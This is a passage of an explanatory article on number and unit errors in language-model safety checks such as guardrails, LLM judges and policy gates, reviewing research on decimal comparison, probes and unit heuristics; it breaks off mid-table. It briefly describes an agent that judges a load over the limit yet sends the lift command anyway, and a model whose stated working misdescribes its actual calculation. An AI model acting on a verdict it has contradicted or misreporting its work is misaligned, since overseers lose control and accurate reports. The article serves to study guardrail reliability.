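# Number and Unit Errors in Language-Model Safety Checks

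## How a numerical safety check works and where a language model enters it

A numerical safety check tests whether a quantity is within a stated limit, and includes any conversion or addition the test needs. Pharmacists check doses this way, and crane operators check loads. Large language models (LLMs), the text-generating programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, now make some of these checks too. Many LLMs also work as agents that book flights, issue refunds or send commands to machines. The companies that run them supply written rules for these actions, and some of the rules contain a number. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, give "refunds above $50 require approval" as an example from commercial software, and note that an agent can break such a rule through an honest mistake as well as under attack.

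A guardrail is a component that inspects a proposed action or output and can block or change it before it takes effect. If a guardrail's rule contains a number, the guardrail must include a numerical safety check. The check looks trivial, which is probably why people seldom examine its parts.

### Six steps and one box

Suppose a robot's gripper may lift at most 20 lb, and the next box weighs 9.5 kg. Lifting the box would break the rule, even though 9.5 is well below 20. *Units and Systems of Measurement* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, defines the ordinary pound as exactly 0.45359237 kg, so the box weighs 20.9 lb and the limit is 9.07 kg.

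Getting from the text to the right verdict takes six steps, and any one of them can fail while the others go well.

1. Find the value. The box's record may list its dimensions, an order number and two masses, one for the contents and one for the whole package. The gripper lifts the whole package, so the right figure is 9.5. If the contents weigh 8.2 kg and the check picks up that figure, it arrives at 18.1 lb and passes the box.
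2. Read its unit. The limit has a unit as well, and a check that ignores both compares 9.5 with 20.
3. Convert. Either direction will do, kilograms into pounds or pounds into kilograms. The rough rule of two pounds to the kilogram gives 19 lb, which is on the wrong side of the limit.
4. Add or project, where the rule needs it. A single box needs neither. But if the 9.5 kg were an 8.5 kg box on a 1 kg tray, a check of the box alone would find 18.7 lb and pass it. Projection is the same step applied to a later moment, such as the charge left in a battery at the end of a trip.
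5. Compare with the limit. Here 20.9 exceeds 20. The wording matters at the edge: "at most 20" admits a load of exactly 20 lb and "under 20" does not.
6. Act on the verdict. The system can block the lift, ask a person, or substitute a permitted action. An agent that writes "over the limit" and then sends the lift command anyway has got five steps right and still broken the rule.

The same check applies to spending. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an account that has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget when an agent proposes to spend 70 more. Although 70 is below the limit, the total would be 130, which is 30 over. The paper also shows that the last step can do more than approve or reject the request, since a system may reduce the 70 to the remaining 40 if the task allows a smaller amount.

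The list does not cover what to do when a step's input is missing, as when a record gives "9.5" without a unit. Sankar and colleagues designed their software to be "fail-closed", meaning that it denies the action if any data the rule needs are missing or malformed. A language model can instead guess the missing data, and its answer may not show that it guessed.

### Misses, false alarms and the margin

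A miss, or false negative, is a violation that the check passes as safe. Passing the 9.5 kg box is a miss. A false alarm, or false positive, is a permitted action that the check blocks. Blocking an 8 kg box, which weighs 17.6 lb, is a false alarm.

Every slip in the list above leads to a miss, but only because lifting that particular box is a violation. The same mistake can also block a safe lift. If a gripper has a limit of 20 kg and a box weighs 30 lb (13.6 kg), the box is within the limit, but a check that ignores units compares 30 with 20 and blocks the lift. Such a check can therefore err either way. It lets violations through when the limit is in the smaller unit and stops legitimate work when the limit is in the larger one.

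The two errors have different consequences. A miss on the gripper may drop a heavy box on someone's foot, wear out a joint, or do nothing at all if the manufacturer left some reserve. A false alarm sends the box to a person, who loses a few minutes. In other settings, the difference in harm is larger. Hong and colleagues argue that risk-averse companies care less about how an agent usually behaves than about whether they can rule out certain actions, such as making irreversible transactions or leaking patient databases.

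False alarms still matter. Most proposed actions in ordinary work are permitted, so a check has many more chances to raise a false alarm than to miss a violation. If 990 boxes out of 1,000 are light enough, a check that wrongly stops 2% of them causes about 20 stoppages, but it can miss at most ten violations. In a hospital, blocking a dose that a patient needs is itself a harm. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) therefore separates the rate of missed violations, which it calls false acceptance, from the rate of false alarms, which it calls false rejection. It argues that a check is worth having only if the errors it prevents outweigh the cost of running it plus the good actions it blocks.

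How easily a check goes wrong depends a good deal on how close the case is. The margin is the distance between a quantity and its limit, as a ratio or as the logarithm of that ratio. For the box the ratio is 20.9 to 20, or 1.047: the load is a little under 5% too heavy. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, give a logarithmic version that keeps numerals and units in separate terms. For two quantities with numerals r₁ and r₂ and units u₁ and u₂, where s(u) is the size of a unit relative to some base unit, their Quantity Margin is

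QM = log r₁ − log r₂ + log s(u₁) − log s(u₂).

A positive margin means the first quantity is larger. In the paper's example, which compares 110 cm with 1.2 m, the margin is about −0.04 with base-10 logarithms, because 110 cm is the shorter length even though 110 is the larger number.

If we subtract the limit's logarithm from the box's, the numerals contribute log 9.5 − log 20 = −0.32. With the kilogram as the base unit, the units contribute +0.34. The total is +0.02, so the box is slightly over the limit. The example is difficult because the numerals alone strongly suggest "safe", and the units outweigh them only slightly.

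The margin also determines how large an error can be before the check gives the wrong result. Converting at two pounds to the kilogram gives a weight about 9% too low. This wrongly passes any box between 9.07 and 10 kg, but a 15 kg box comes out at 30 lb instead of 33, and the check still blocks it. Ignoring the units makes the weight too low by a factor of 2.2, which wrongly passes everything from 9.07 kg up to 20 kg.

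### Four jobs for the model

Where the language model sits decides which of these mistakes it can make. A few terms are needed first.

A model processes text as tokens, short chunks that may be a word, part of a word or a few digits. Models split numbers into tokens differently. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) notes that Meta's Llama 3 groups digits in threes. The tokens themselves don't carry a magnitude, so a model has to learn from its training text that 0.5, ½ and 50% are the same value. Ni distinguishes this ability from doing arithmetic correctly, and argues that a model can have either without the other. In a safety check, reading and comparing numbers depend mostly on the first ability, while converting and adding them depend mostly on the second.

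In step-by-step reasoning, the model writes out intermediate working before its answer. It can then use the line "9.5 × 2.2046 = 20.94" when it produces the verdict. A tool call is a model's structured request to run an outside program, such as a calculator or a robot command. The order to lift the box is a tool call. A symbolic checker is ordinary code or a logic solver that evaluates a rule exactly, without a language model making the decision.

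With those in hand, four roles are worth telling apart. The table lists who performs each step in a typical arrangement of each.

| Step | Agent checks itself | Separate LLM judge | Model wrote the rule's code | Model calls a calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the value | model | model | code, from a field the model chose | model |
| Read the unit | model | model | code, on an assumption the model wrote in | model |
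| Convert | model | model | code | calculator, with a factor the model chose |
| Add or project | model | model | code | calculator, over items the model listed |
| Compare | model | model | code | either |
| Act | model | surrounding software | surrounding software | model |

Having the agent check itself is the simplest arrangement and seems to be a common one. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a setup in which the operator puts the policy in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any conversation, and relies on the model's reasoning for compliance. All six steps then happen inside one model, which is also carrying out the task. If the model misreads the box's weight as 9.5 lb, the mistake affects both its plan and its check, and no other component can catch it.

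An LLM judge is a language model asked to decide whether an action or text breaks a written rule. Because it runs separately from the agent, ordinary software can enforce its verdict and stop an agent that would have lifted the box anyway. The judge still has to find, read, convert, add and compare the numbers. It also depends on what the operator shows it. If it receives the command to lift box 17 but not the box's record, it doesn't have the 9.5 it needs to convert.

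When a model writes the rule's code, it finishes before the first box arrives. Translating a rule from ordinary language into code or logic is called autoformalization. For the gripper, the result might be a single line that allows the lift if the mass is at most 20. Whether that line is right depends on the unit the database uses for mass. If the mass field holds kilograms, the code consistently passes every box up to 44 lb.

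*PolicyGuard* (2026) documents one such error. A model converted an airline's policy into a checklist for a second model to apply, and the checklist set the free-bag allowance for certain passengers at 3, where the policy grants 4. A verifier that relied on the checklist alone would refuse a passenger's legitimate fourth bag, and correct arithmetic at later steps could not prevent this false alarm. The verifier also had the original policy in its prompt, so it might have caught the error. Code cannot catch such errors because, as Yu and colleagues put it, an enforcement layer without judgment executes defects exactly as written. However, people can review the code once, before it is used. Sankar and colleagues draft their rules with an automated aid, then review and correct them by hand before using the resulting policy gate, a symbolic checker placed in front of an agent's tool calls.

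When a language model calls a calculator, it hands over little besides the arithmetic. Hong and colleagues stress that an agent chooses when to call a tool, which tool to call and what arguments to pass. If the model enters 9.5 × 0.4536 when it should have divided, the calculator correctly returns 4.3, but the result is useless as a check. The calculator also can't help if the model never calls it because 9.5 looked obviously smaller than 20.

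Real systems mix these roles. A judge may have a calculator, and an agent that checks itself may still have to pass a policy gate later. This makes it hard to say what the model got wrong without knowing which step it was performing.

### Grounds for suspicion, and against it

Someone reading a log of safety verdicts from a language model cannot tell from the style which ones involved a unit conversion. For example, "The box weighs 9.5 kg, which is within the gripper's 20 lb limit" is false, because 9.5 kg is about 20.9 lb, but it gives both units and reads the same as a correct verdict on an 8 kg box.

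A model's written working is of limited help, because it may not describe what the model computed. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, now an old model, added 36 and 59. One internal path approximated the sum while another computed its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described carrying the 1, as taught in school. The answer was correct, but the example shows that a model's explanation can be plausible without describing the calculation it performed. On a harder task, finding the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that Anthropic's tools found no trace of.

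Earlier models also made some well-known elementary errors, such as ranking 9.11 above 9.9. Ni treats such errors as a sign that a model can be fluent with words without being competent with numbers.

Yet leading models' recent results in mathematics make it hard to believe that they cannot multiply 9.5 by 2.2. Quanta Magazine reported that in September 2026, 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up". An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, and Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes the "full confidence" of the community around Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. When another prominent open problem, in discrete geometry, was settled by a model, OpenAI stressed that it was a general-purpose reasoning model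 and not one trained specifically for mathematics.

A language model can almost certainly do the arithmetic, but that doesn't settle whether a given model does it when a rule calls for it and nobody has asked to see the working. The model in the guardrail may also be much smaller. Sankar and colleagues point to compact models that run on a device within tight limits of time and computing power, and an operator who has to check every tool call has an obvious reason to prefer them.

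A search for a proof also tolerates more failure than a safety check does. It can go wrong thousands of times, because Lean rejects the bad attempts and one good one is enough. Lean is a symbolic checker, so the strongest evidence of what models can do comes from settings where a symbolic checker verified their output. A model that serves as the guardrail has no such check behind it unless someone builds one. It gets one attempt at each box, and if it approves the 9.5 kg box, the gripper lifts it.

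## Comparing bare numbers

Comparing a value with its limit is the easiest of the six steps in a numerical safety check to study alone, because researchers can give a model two numbers without units and ask which is larger. Language models' best-known numerical mistake was a wrong answer to this kind of question.

### The 2024 mistake and how models answer now

In 2024 users noticed that leading chatbots ranked 9.11 above 9.9. Java Tech Enthusiast, in *LLMs Misjudge Simple Number Comparison*, credits the discovery to the prompt engineer Riley Goodside and lists GPT-4o, Gemini Advanced and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the models that got it wrong. TechNode reported the same error in two Chinese chatbots, Moonshot's Kimi and ByteDance's Doubao. Baidu's and Tencent's chatbots answered correctly, Tencent's by subtracting 9.9 from 9.11 and getting a negative number. ChatGPT and Kimi answered correctly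 once users added "in terms of numerical value" to the question, so they evidently could compare decimals but hadn't done so at first.

Opper's *Is 9.11 bigger than 9.9?* tested four recent leading models on this question, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3, and all four answered correctly. Two of them first rewrote 9.9 as 9.90. This is thin evidence because it comes from a single question, one so notorious that it probably appeared many times in newer models' training data.

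For the small models that operators may prefer as guards, the evidence is older and less encouraging. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) asked several models with downloadable weights to compare 9.8 and 9.11. Among the versions trained to follow instructions, Llama-3.1-8B (8 billion weights) was wrong 100% of the time, Llama-3.1-70B 70%, Mistral-7B 25% and Gemma-2B 5%. The exact percentages are doubtful, because Sandoval reports ten runs per model, which cannot produce 25% or 5%. Still, Llama-3.1-70B did worse than the much smaller Gemma-2B, which suggests that size is a poor guide to accuracy.

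In *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B reasoned step by step and still concluded that 9.11 is larger than 9.8, because "11 is greater than 8". In *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025), a model about a fifth of that size rewrote 8.9 as 8.90 and correctly judged it larger than 8.11. Operators should expect a guard that runs on a 2024 Llama to make the same mistake as Qwen2.5-7B. The mistake is much less likely with a current fast model such as Gemini 3.5 Flash, but that should be tested on other pairs of numbers.

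### Why 9.11 looked larger

The usual explanation is tokenization. As Ni describes it, the tokenizer often splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9". The model then compares the last pieces and treats 9.11 as larger because 11 is greater than 9.

Sandoval tested Llama-3.1-8B on five pairs for which comparing the digits after the point as whole numbers gives the wrong answer. The model clearly failed on only two, 9.8 against 9.11 and 10.9 against 10.11. It correctly ranked 8.7 and 8.12, 7.85 and 7.9, and 3.4 and 3.25. Even on 9.8 and 9.11, the result depended on the prompt's layout. The model was wrong in all 1,000 runs when the question and answer were labelled "Q:" and "A:", and right in all 1,000 with a plainer layout. The digits were identical in both layouts, and their tokens almost certainly were too. The split may therefore make the error more likely, but something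 else determines whether it occurs.

There is better evidence that tokenization affects arithmetic in general. In *Number Cookbook*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch with different tokenizers and found that one token per digit worked better for integer addition than tokens of two or three digits. But they could not get the same benefit by changing the tokenizer of a model that was already trained, which disrupted what the model had learned. A guard's operator can therefore choose a model with a better tokenizer but can't add one to a model that is already trained.

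Another explanation is that the question is ambiguous. In software versions and manual sections, 9.11 comes after 9.9. 16x Eval, a software vendor, argues on its blog that a model without context has to guess which reading the user wants, and that newer models now default to the mathematical one. The effect of adding "in terms of numerical value" fits this explanation well. Qwen2.5-7B's answer is harder to explain this way, because it described the task as comparing "decimal numbers" and still ranked 11 above 8. However, a model's written working may not describe what it computed.

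A variant of this idea involves dates. Some people write September 11 as 9.11, which might explain why Llama made errors with 9.11 and not with 8.12. But it also made errors with 10.11, and October 11 is no more famous than August 12.

If ambiguity is the main cause, most safety rules are at little risk, because units such as milligrams or dollars show that a number is not a version number. The exception would be a rule about versions. A model that now assumes decimals could wrongly block 9.11 under a rule that allows "version 9.9 or later".

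Models may also confuse how large a number is with how it is written. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of integers from 0 to 999. They then tried to predict the ratings from the distance between the numbers on a logarithmic scale and from edit distance, the number of characters one must change, insert or delete to turn one string into the other. The edit distance between 100 and 200, for example, is 1. Numerical distance alone explained about 61% of the variation in the ratings, edit distance alone about 21%, and the two together about 73%. Labelling the inputs as integers reduced the share for edit distance to about 16%. Tokenization can't explain this result, because each integer was a single token in every model tested.

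The mixture can lead a model to make the wrong practical choice. The researchers told each model that it needed a compound at about 785 parts per million and had two test tubes, one at 685 and one at 791. The correct tube is 791, but 685 shares more digits with the target. Over 6,474 such problems with three-digit numbers, Llama-3.1-8B chose the wrong tube 37% of the time, Llama-3.1-70B 11% and GPT-4o 0.02%. With five-digit numbers, the rates rose to 47%, 19% and 0.4%. The gap between GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B is large enough to matter to an operator choosing a guard to save money.

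These problems test which number is closer, whereas checking a limit requires knowing which is larger. Edit distance can make 9.11 and 9.9 look alike or different, but it can't determine which is larger. The study therefore shows that the way a number is spelled affects judgments of quantity, but it only partly explains the 9.11 error. *Exposing Numeracy Gaps* (2025) also blames training that treats numbers as strings, after finding that all the models it tested were very poor at counting the numbers hidden in strings of mixed characters. It inferred this cause from the failure and did not test it.

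### A repair inside one model

Sandoval also changed the model's computation directly. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads, units that carry information from one token to another. Sandoval ran the question in the layout that worked, recorded the output of the attention heads in layer 10, and copied it into a run with the layout that failed. The model then answered correctly. Copying in the opposite direction made a correct run go wrong, which is good evidence that the prompt's layout affects the answer through this layer. Copying at layer 9 or 11 instead did not help. Within layer 10, copying any eight of the sixteen even-numbered heads was enough to correct the answer, but copying only seven never was.

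The result is neat, but its scope is very narrow. The repair fixed 9.8 against 9.11 and failed on 10.9 against 10.11, and the other three pairs had no error to fix. The 1,000 successful trials are also weaker evidence than they seem. Sandoval set the model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most probable token every time, so the trials are close to one trial repeated. The write-up also has an unresolved discrepancy, because the appendix prints the working prompt with "Q:" and "A:" labels, the layout that always fails according to the main text.

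NYU Tandon announced a 60% improvement in accuracy in *Researchers fix Llama-3.1-8B reasoning errors with 8 even attention heads*. In the paper, 60% is the share of the attention pattern that must be replaced for the repair to work. The repair also has to copy from a run in a good layout, and an operator who has found a good layout can simply use it.

### What a model holds and what it answers

When a model gives a wrong verdict, it may have failed to determine which number was larger, or it may have determined this correctly but output the wrong answer. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) tried to distinguish these cases in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*.

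They used probes. As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a hidden state for every token, which is a list of a few thousand numbers. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b,

where h is the hidden state, w the list of weights and b a constant. Researchers fit w and b on examples whose answers they know, while leaving the model itself alone, and then try the probe on new examples. If such a simple formula can recover the right answer, the hidden state must contain it in an accessible form.

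Each test question paired a number in scientific notation with one in ordinary notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. One set of probes estimated the size of each number as a base-2 logarithm. For Mistral-7B, the typical error was 2.3% on these artificial questions and 19% on numbers in real scientific papers. When the two numbers were within about 15% of each other, ranking them by these estimates was no better than chance. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) had similarly reported that linear probes found number values in hidden states but could not reconstruct the exact input.

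A different probe did much better. It used the hidden state at the end of the question to predict only whether the first number was larger. The table compares its accuracy with that of the models' own answers on the same 1,600 test questions, before and after extra training on this task. All figures are percentages, and guessing would score 50.

| Model | Own answer | Probe | Own answer after extra training |
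|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8 | 98.4 | 94.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0 | 96.4 | 95.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4 | 93.5 | 87.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8 | 95.6 | 86.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2 | 97.4 | 84.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 98.9 | 96.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 92.1 | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.2 | – | – |

The blanks are there because OpenAI does not release the hidden states of its models.

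The gap between the first two columns is large, but the probe had learned from 8,000 labelled questions, while the model had seen one example in its prompt. When Yuchi and colleagues trained the models on the same kind of question, the models' average score rose from 57% to 92%. Adding the probe's error to the training objective raised it to 95%, though Llama-3.1-8B got slightly worse. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from the models' unfamiliarity with the task. The researchers also point out that a probe shows what information is present in a model, but not whether the model uses it.

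Some wrong answers depended on the order of the numbers rather than their values. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always named the second number. When the researchers swapped the numbers in the prompt's one example, Llama-2-7B switched to naming the first. More examples helped every model, with little further gain after about five. A guard prompt with a single worked case ending in "allowed" might similarly lead the model to repeat that verdict instead of checking the number.

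A small model used as a guardrail can therefore give the wrong verdict even when the right answer could be read from its activations just before. An operator with access to the weights could train the model to compare numbers, or use a probe's output instead of the verdict. Using a probe would require care, because probes fitted on ordinary decimals did much worse on scientific notation, and vice versa.

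These failure rates are for comparing numbers written in different notations. Yuchi and colleagues mention in a footnote that models compared numbers in the same notation with 100% accuracy. This is probably compatible with Llama-3.1-8B's trouble over 9.8 and 9.11, because their test used randomly generated numbers, mostly long ones, in which such pairs would rarely turn up. A check that compares 9.5 with 20 is therefore much less likely to go wrong than one that compares a sensor reading of 5.7 × 10² with a limit of 580.

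Accuracy depends on the margin here too. When the two numbers were within about 7% of each other, the small models did no better than chance, even with several examples, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini got 75–85% right. The 9.5 kg box is less than 5% over its limit, so if a record gave its weight in scientific notation, the comparison would fall in this range.

### A wider baseline

Number Cookbook, which Yang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, shows that models' errors with numbers extend well beyond a few odd pairs. The benchmark covers 17 tasks from school mathematics, including addition, picking the larger or smaller number, reading off a digit and converting between notations. It applies them to integers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation. After excluding combinations that make no sense or are too hard, it has 41 tests, each with 1,000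 questions at every number length. The models had to answer without tools or written working.

The best models did well on short numbers in familiar forms. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2 picked the larger of two integers with high accuracy up to about 20 digits, far longer than any dose or payload limit. Average accuracy across the tasks fell below 20% on fractions and scientific notation, even with one to four digits. GPT-4o's accuracy on integer addition also fell with length, from nearly 100% on the shortest numbers to about 15% on the longest.

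The comparison scores include copying errors because the model had to write out the larger number in full. Choosing the right number but dropping a digit counted as an error. With decimals of 61 to 100 digits, answers were 30 to 60 digits too long or too short, which looks more like a failure to copy than a failure to compare. A guard that only has to output "over" or "under" avoids this problem.

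Ni reran the benchmark on newer models in 2026, again asking for direct answers. GPT-5.4 scored 77% on the shorter lengths and 40% on the longer ones, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 82% and 50%, and Gemini 3 on its minimal reasoning setting scored 93% and 63%. In decimal comparisons, Claude stayed above 90% on much longer numbers than the other models did. These figures are best treated as rough, because Ni counts 44 combinations where the benchmark has 41 and credits the benchmark to the wrong authors. But they suggest that leading models in 2026 still made mistakes on long or unusual numbers when they had to answer immediately.

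### Zero-error horizons

An average reveals little about where a model's first mistake lies. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, proposes measuring this directly with the zero-error horizon, the largest n for which a model correctly answers every problem of size n or smaller. Each horizon applies to one model, one type of problem and one exact prompt wording. For multiplication, the size of a problem is the larger of its two factors. Finding the horizon requires testing every problem in order of size until the model gets one wrong.

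GPT-5.2's horizon for multiplication was 126. It got all 15,876 products of numbers up to 126 right, then gave 127 × 82 as 10,314 instead of 10,414. Sato queried the model through OpenAI's programming interface and told it to answer with only the integer, which left no room for written working. The parity question asked whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. GPT-5.2 was right for every string of up to four characters but answered "odd" for 11000, which contains two 1s.

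The failure rate for each error is unknown because the method stops at the first one. GPT-5.2 might miss one product in 200 at that size, or one in five. Sato reports that the version with extended reasoning in the ChatGPT web interface also failed often at judging whether a string of parentheses balances, but he does not report it failing on the multiplication or the parity.

Qwen2.5, a family of open models, shows most clearly what the horizon adds to an average. The 32- and 72-billion-weight versions both got 98.6% of products up to 99 × 99 right, but their horizons were 33 and 42. Someone who saw only the 98.6% might assume that the rare errors were among the largest numbers. The horizon also changes with the prompt's wording. For Qwen2.5-3B, it was 15 with one prompt and 9 with another, so Sato advises measuring with several prompts and keeping the lowest value.

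GPT-5.2's product was 1% too low, so a safety check that used it would miss a violation only if the limit lay between 10,314 and 10,414. Most of the larger Qwen models' errors were similar, off by a multiple of ten up to 100. The parity error has no such margin, so a rule that depends on the parity of a status code like 11000 would get the wrong answer.

Sato did not measure a horizon for comparing numbers and tested no OpenAI model later than GPT-5.2. Opper included GPT-5.5 but asked it only about 9.11 and 9.9, so these tests don't show whether later models still get 127 × 82 wrong. The paper prints the commands for all three errors, so anyone with an OpenAI account can rerun them in a few minutes.

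## Comparing and converting quantities with units

A model that reliably compares decimals without units can still fail when the reading and the limit are in different units, as with the 9.5 kg box and the 20 lb gripper. Sasaki and colleagues studied this kind of comparison in isolation, using questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The models had to answer immediately with the larger quantity, so they could not write out a conversion first.

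### How accuracy depends on the margin

The study covered seven models with downloadable weights. Five were base models, which have learned to predict text but not to follow instructions: Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights, and Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion. The other two were the instruction-following versions of the two smaller Qwen3 models. The study used five sets of units. Three stayed within one system (metric length, metric mass and imperial length), and two mixed metric with imperial, one for length and one for mass. The mixed mass set includes kilograms and pounds, the two units in the gripper example.

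The researchers sorted 5,000 comparisons into 18 bins by their Quantity Margin, the logarithmic distance between the two quantities. The margin is the difference between the logarithms of the two numerals (the numeral gap) plus the difference between the logarithms of the two unit sizes (the unit gap).

| Comparison | Numeral gap | Unit gap | Quantity Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 cm against 1.2 m | +1.96 | −2.00 | −0.04 |
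| 9.5 kg against 20 lb | −0.32 | +0.34 | +0.02 |

In both comparisons, the gaps are in opposite directions and almost cancel, and the models' errors clustered in cases like these. The paper plots its 18 bins as curves, but an appendix gives accuracy in eight wider intervals, apparently for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. The table below restates these intervals as ratios. Each range includes both the cases where the first quantity was larger and the cases where the second was. Guessing would score 50%.

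| Larger quantity divided by smaller | Accuracy, writing out the quantity | Accuracy, choosing A or B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.6 | 75–79% | 79–82% |
| 1.6 to 3.2 | 87–88% | 91–93% |
| 3.2 to 10 | 92–93% | 97–99% |
| 10 to 100 | 100% | 100% |

Sasaki and colleagues call a comparison a boundary case if its margin is within 0.2 of zero. With base-10 logarithms, 0.2 corresponds to a ratio of 1.58, so a quantity can be 58% over its limit and still count as a boundary case. For the gripper, which has a 20 lb limit, this zone extends to boxes of 31.7 lb (14.4 kg), which few people would call close to the limit. The model got more than a fifth of the comparisons in this zone wrong, and about one in eight wrong when one quantity was two or three times the other.

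These rates don't carry over directly to a guardrail, because the questions used many pairs of units, while a real rule usually involves one fixed pair, on which a model might do better or worse than average. Comparisons that mixed metric and imperial units tended to be harder than those within one system, so a model may do worse than average on the gripper's rule.

Models also tended to do better when the prompt asked for the larger quantity instead of the smaller, and when it spelled out "centimeter" instead of writing "cm", though neither effect held in every setting. Swapping the order of the two quantities changed the small Qwen3 model's choice in about 6% of comparisons. An operator can easily spell out the units but has less control over the order, because a fixed template always puts the reading and the limit in the same places, so any bias from the order affects every check.

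### Two cues instead of a conversion

A person comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m will probably convert 1.2 m to 120 cm first. Sasaki and colleagues asked whether models do something equivalent internally, or whether they use a cruder process that identifies the larger numeral and the larger unit separately, then weighs these two cues against each other. The cruder process works for 5 km against 3 m, because 5 km has both the larger numeral and the larger unit. It has trouble with 110 cm against 1.2 m, because the cues conflict and neither shows how much the difference in units outweighs the difference in numerals.

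To compare the two accounts, the researchers measured how strongly a model preferred one answer over the other:

preference = ℓ(first quantity) − ℓ(second quantity),

where ℓ is the average log-probability that the model assigns to the tokens of that answer. They then fitted simple formulas that predict this preference from different inputs. The quality of each prediction is its R², the share of the variation in preference that the formula accounts for on new examples. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. These are the results for the 4-billion-weight base model on metric lengths:

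| What the formula knows | R², all comparisons | R², boundary cases |
|---|---|---|
| The Quantity Margin | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Both quantities on one common scale | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Only which numeral is larger and which unit is larger | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Roughly how large the numeral gap and the unit gap are | 0.84 | 0.75 |

Near the boundary, two yes-or-no facts account for about three quarters of the variation in the model's preference. These facts can't determine the answer, because they are the same when comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m as when comparing 130 cm with 1.2 m, yet 1.2 m is longer only in the first case. A model that relied on them alone would get one of the two comparisons wrong.

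The formulas may underrate the Quantity Margin because they fit a straight line. A model that converted perfectly might prefer the right answer equally strongly at every margin, and a line fits such a step badly. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with a small neural network in place of the line. Near the boundary, the R² for the Quantity Margin rose to 0.36, against 0.74 for the two gaps given separately. The line's poor fit therefore explains part of the difference, but most of it remains.

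The cue account does worse on lengths that mix metric and imperial units. For these lengths, the two yes-or-no facts had an R² of −0.06 near the boundary, slightly worse than predicting the average, and the rough sizes of the gaps reached only 0.30. One likely reason is that this set contains pairs such as the metre and the yard, which differ by only 9%, so knowing that the metre is larger hardly helps. For mixed masses, which include comparisons of kilograms with pounds, the two facts still reached 0.64.

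A cue may predict a model's answers without helping to produce them. To test this, Sasaki and colleagues altered the models' hidden states using a method called distributed alignment search.

1. Training finds a rotation of the hidden state that puts information about the numeral gap in one part and information about the unit gap in another.
2. The researchers run the model on one question, but overwrite the numeral part with the one from a second question and the unit part with the one from a third.
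3. They add up the two borrowed gaps and check whether the model now gives the answer that the sum implies. If the numeral gap is +2.4 and the unit gap is −2, for example, the model should name the first quantity.

In a version that used matched examples for all the accounts, the answer agreed with the prediction 89% of the time. It agreed 81% of the time when the researchers instead trained the method to find the two quantities on a common scale. Random rotations scored about 50%, the rate expected by chance.

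This is good evidence that the models use the two gaps. But 81% is far above chance, so the hidden states probably also contain some common-scale information, and the researchers say that one model may use both exact and heuristic computation. The cue account is the better description of these models' quick answers, but it doesn't fully explain how the models reach them.

For a guard on the gripper, every reading from 0 to 20 kg has a smaller numeral than the limit but a larger unit. A model that used only those two facts could not tell a permitted 5 kg box from a forbidden 15 kg box. Real models also pick up the rough size of each difference, so the account predicts that they should usually get 5 kg right but will have difficulty with readings around 9 kg. An operator can remove the conflict by giving the model the reading and the limit in the same unit, so that it only has to compare the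 numerals.

A model that writes out its reasoning may not need this help. Sasaki and colleagues print a few outputs from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to reason at length, but they do not measure its accuracy. Given 4.597 cm and 46.431 mm, the model converted the first to 45.97 mm and answered correctly. When one length was over 11,000 times the other, it converted only the larger one and described the smaller as tiny.

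### The same problem in different forms

A conversion in a real check is often one part of a longer calculation. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) tested such calculations with 3,600 short word problems about volumes, lengths, distances and speeds. A program rewrote the quantities in equivalent forms, changing 0.5 to 1/2, 8,230 to 8.23 × 10³, 25% to 0.25, 12 to "twelve", or 2 m to 200 cm, with 1,000 rewrites of each type. The rewrites did not change the correct answer or the unit required for it.

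Atta-Duncan ran the problems on five systems, all with downloadable weights that had been compressed to save memory. Two of them were the same 9-billion-weight Qwen3.5 model at different levels of compression. He turned reasoning off for all but GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that cannot run without it, which he set to low effort. The table shows percentages of correct answers. A problem counts as correct in every form only if the model solved the original and all its rewrites.

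| System | Original form | Every form | Converted units | Fractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.3 | 96.3 | 99.8 | 91.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 4-bit | 99.5 | 94.2 | 99.7 | 92.8 |
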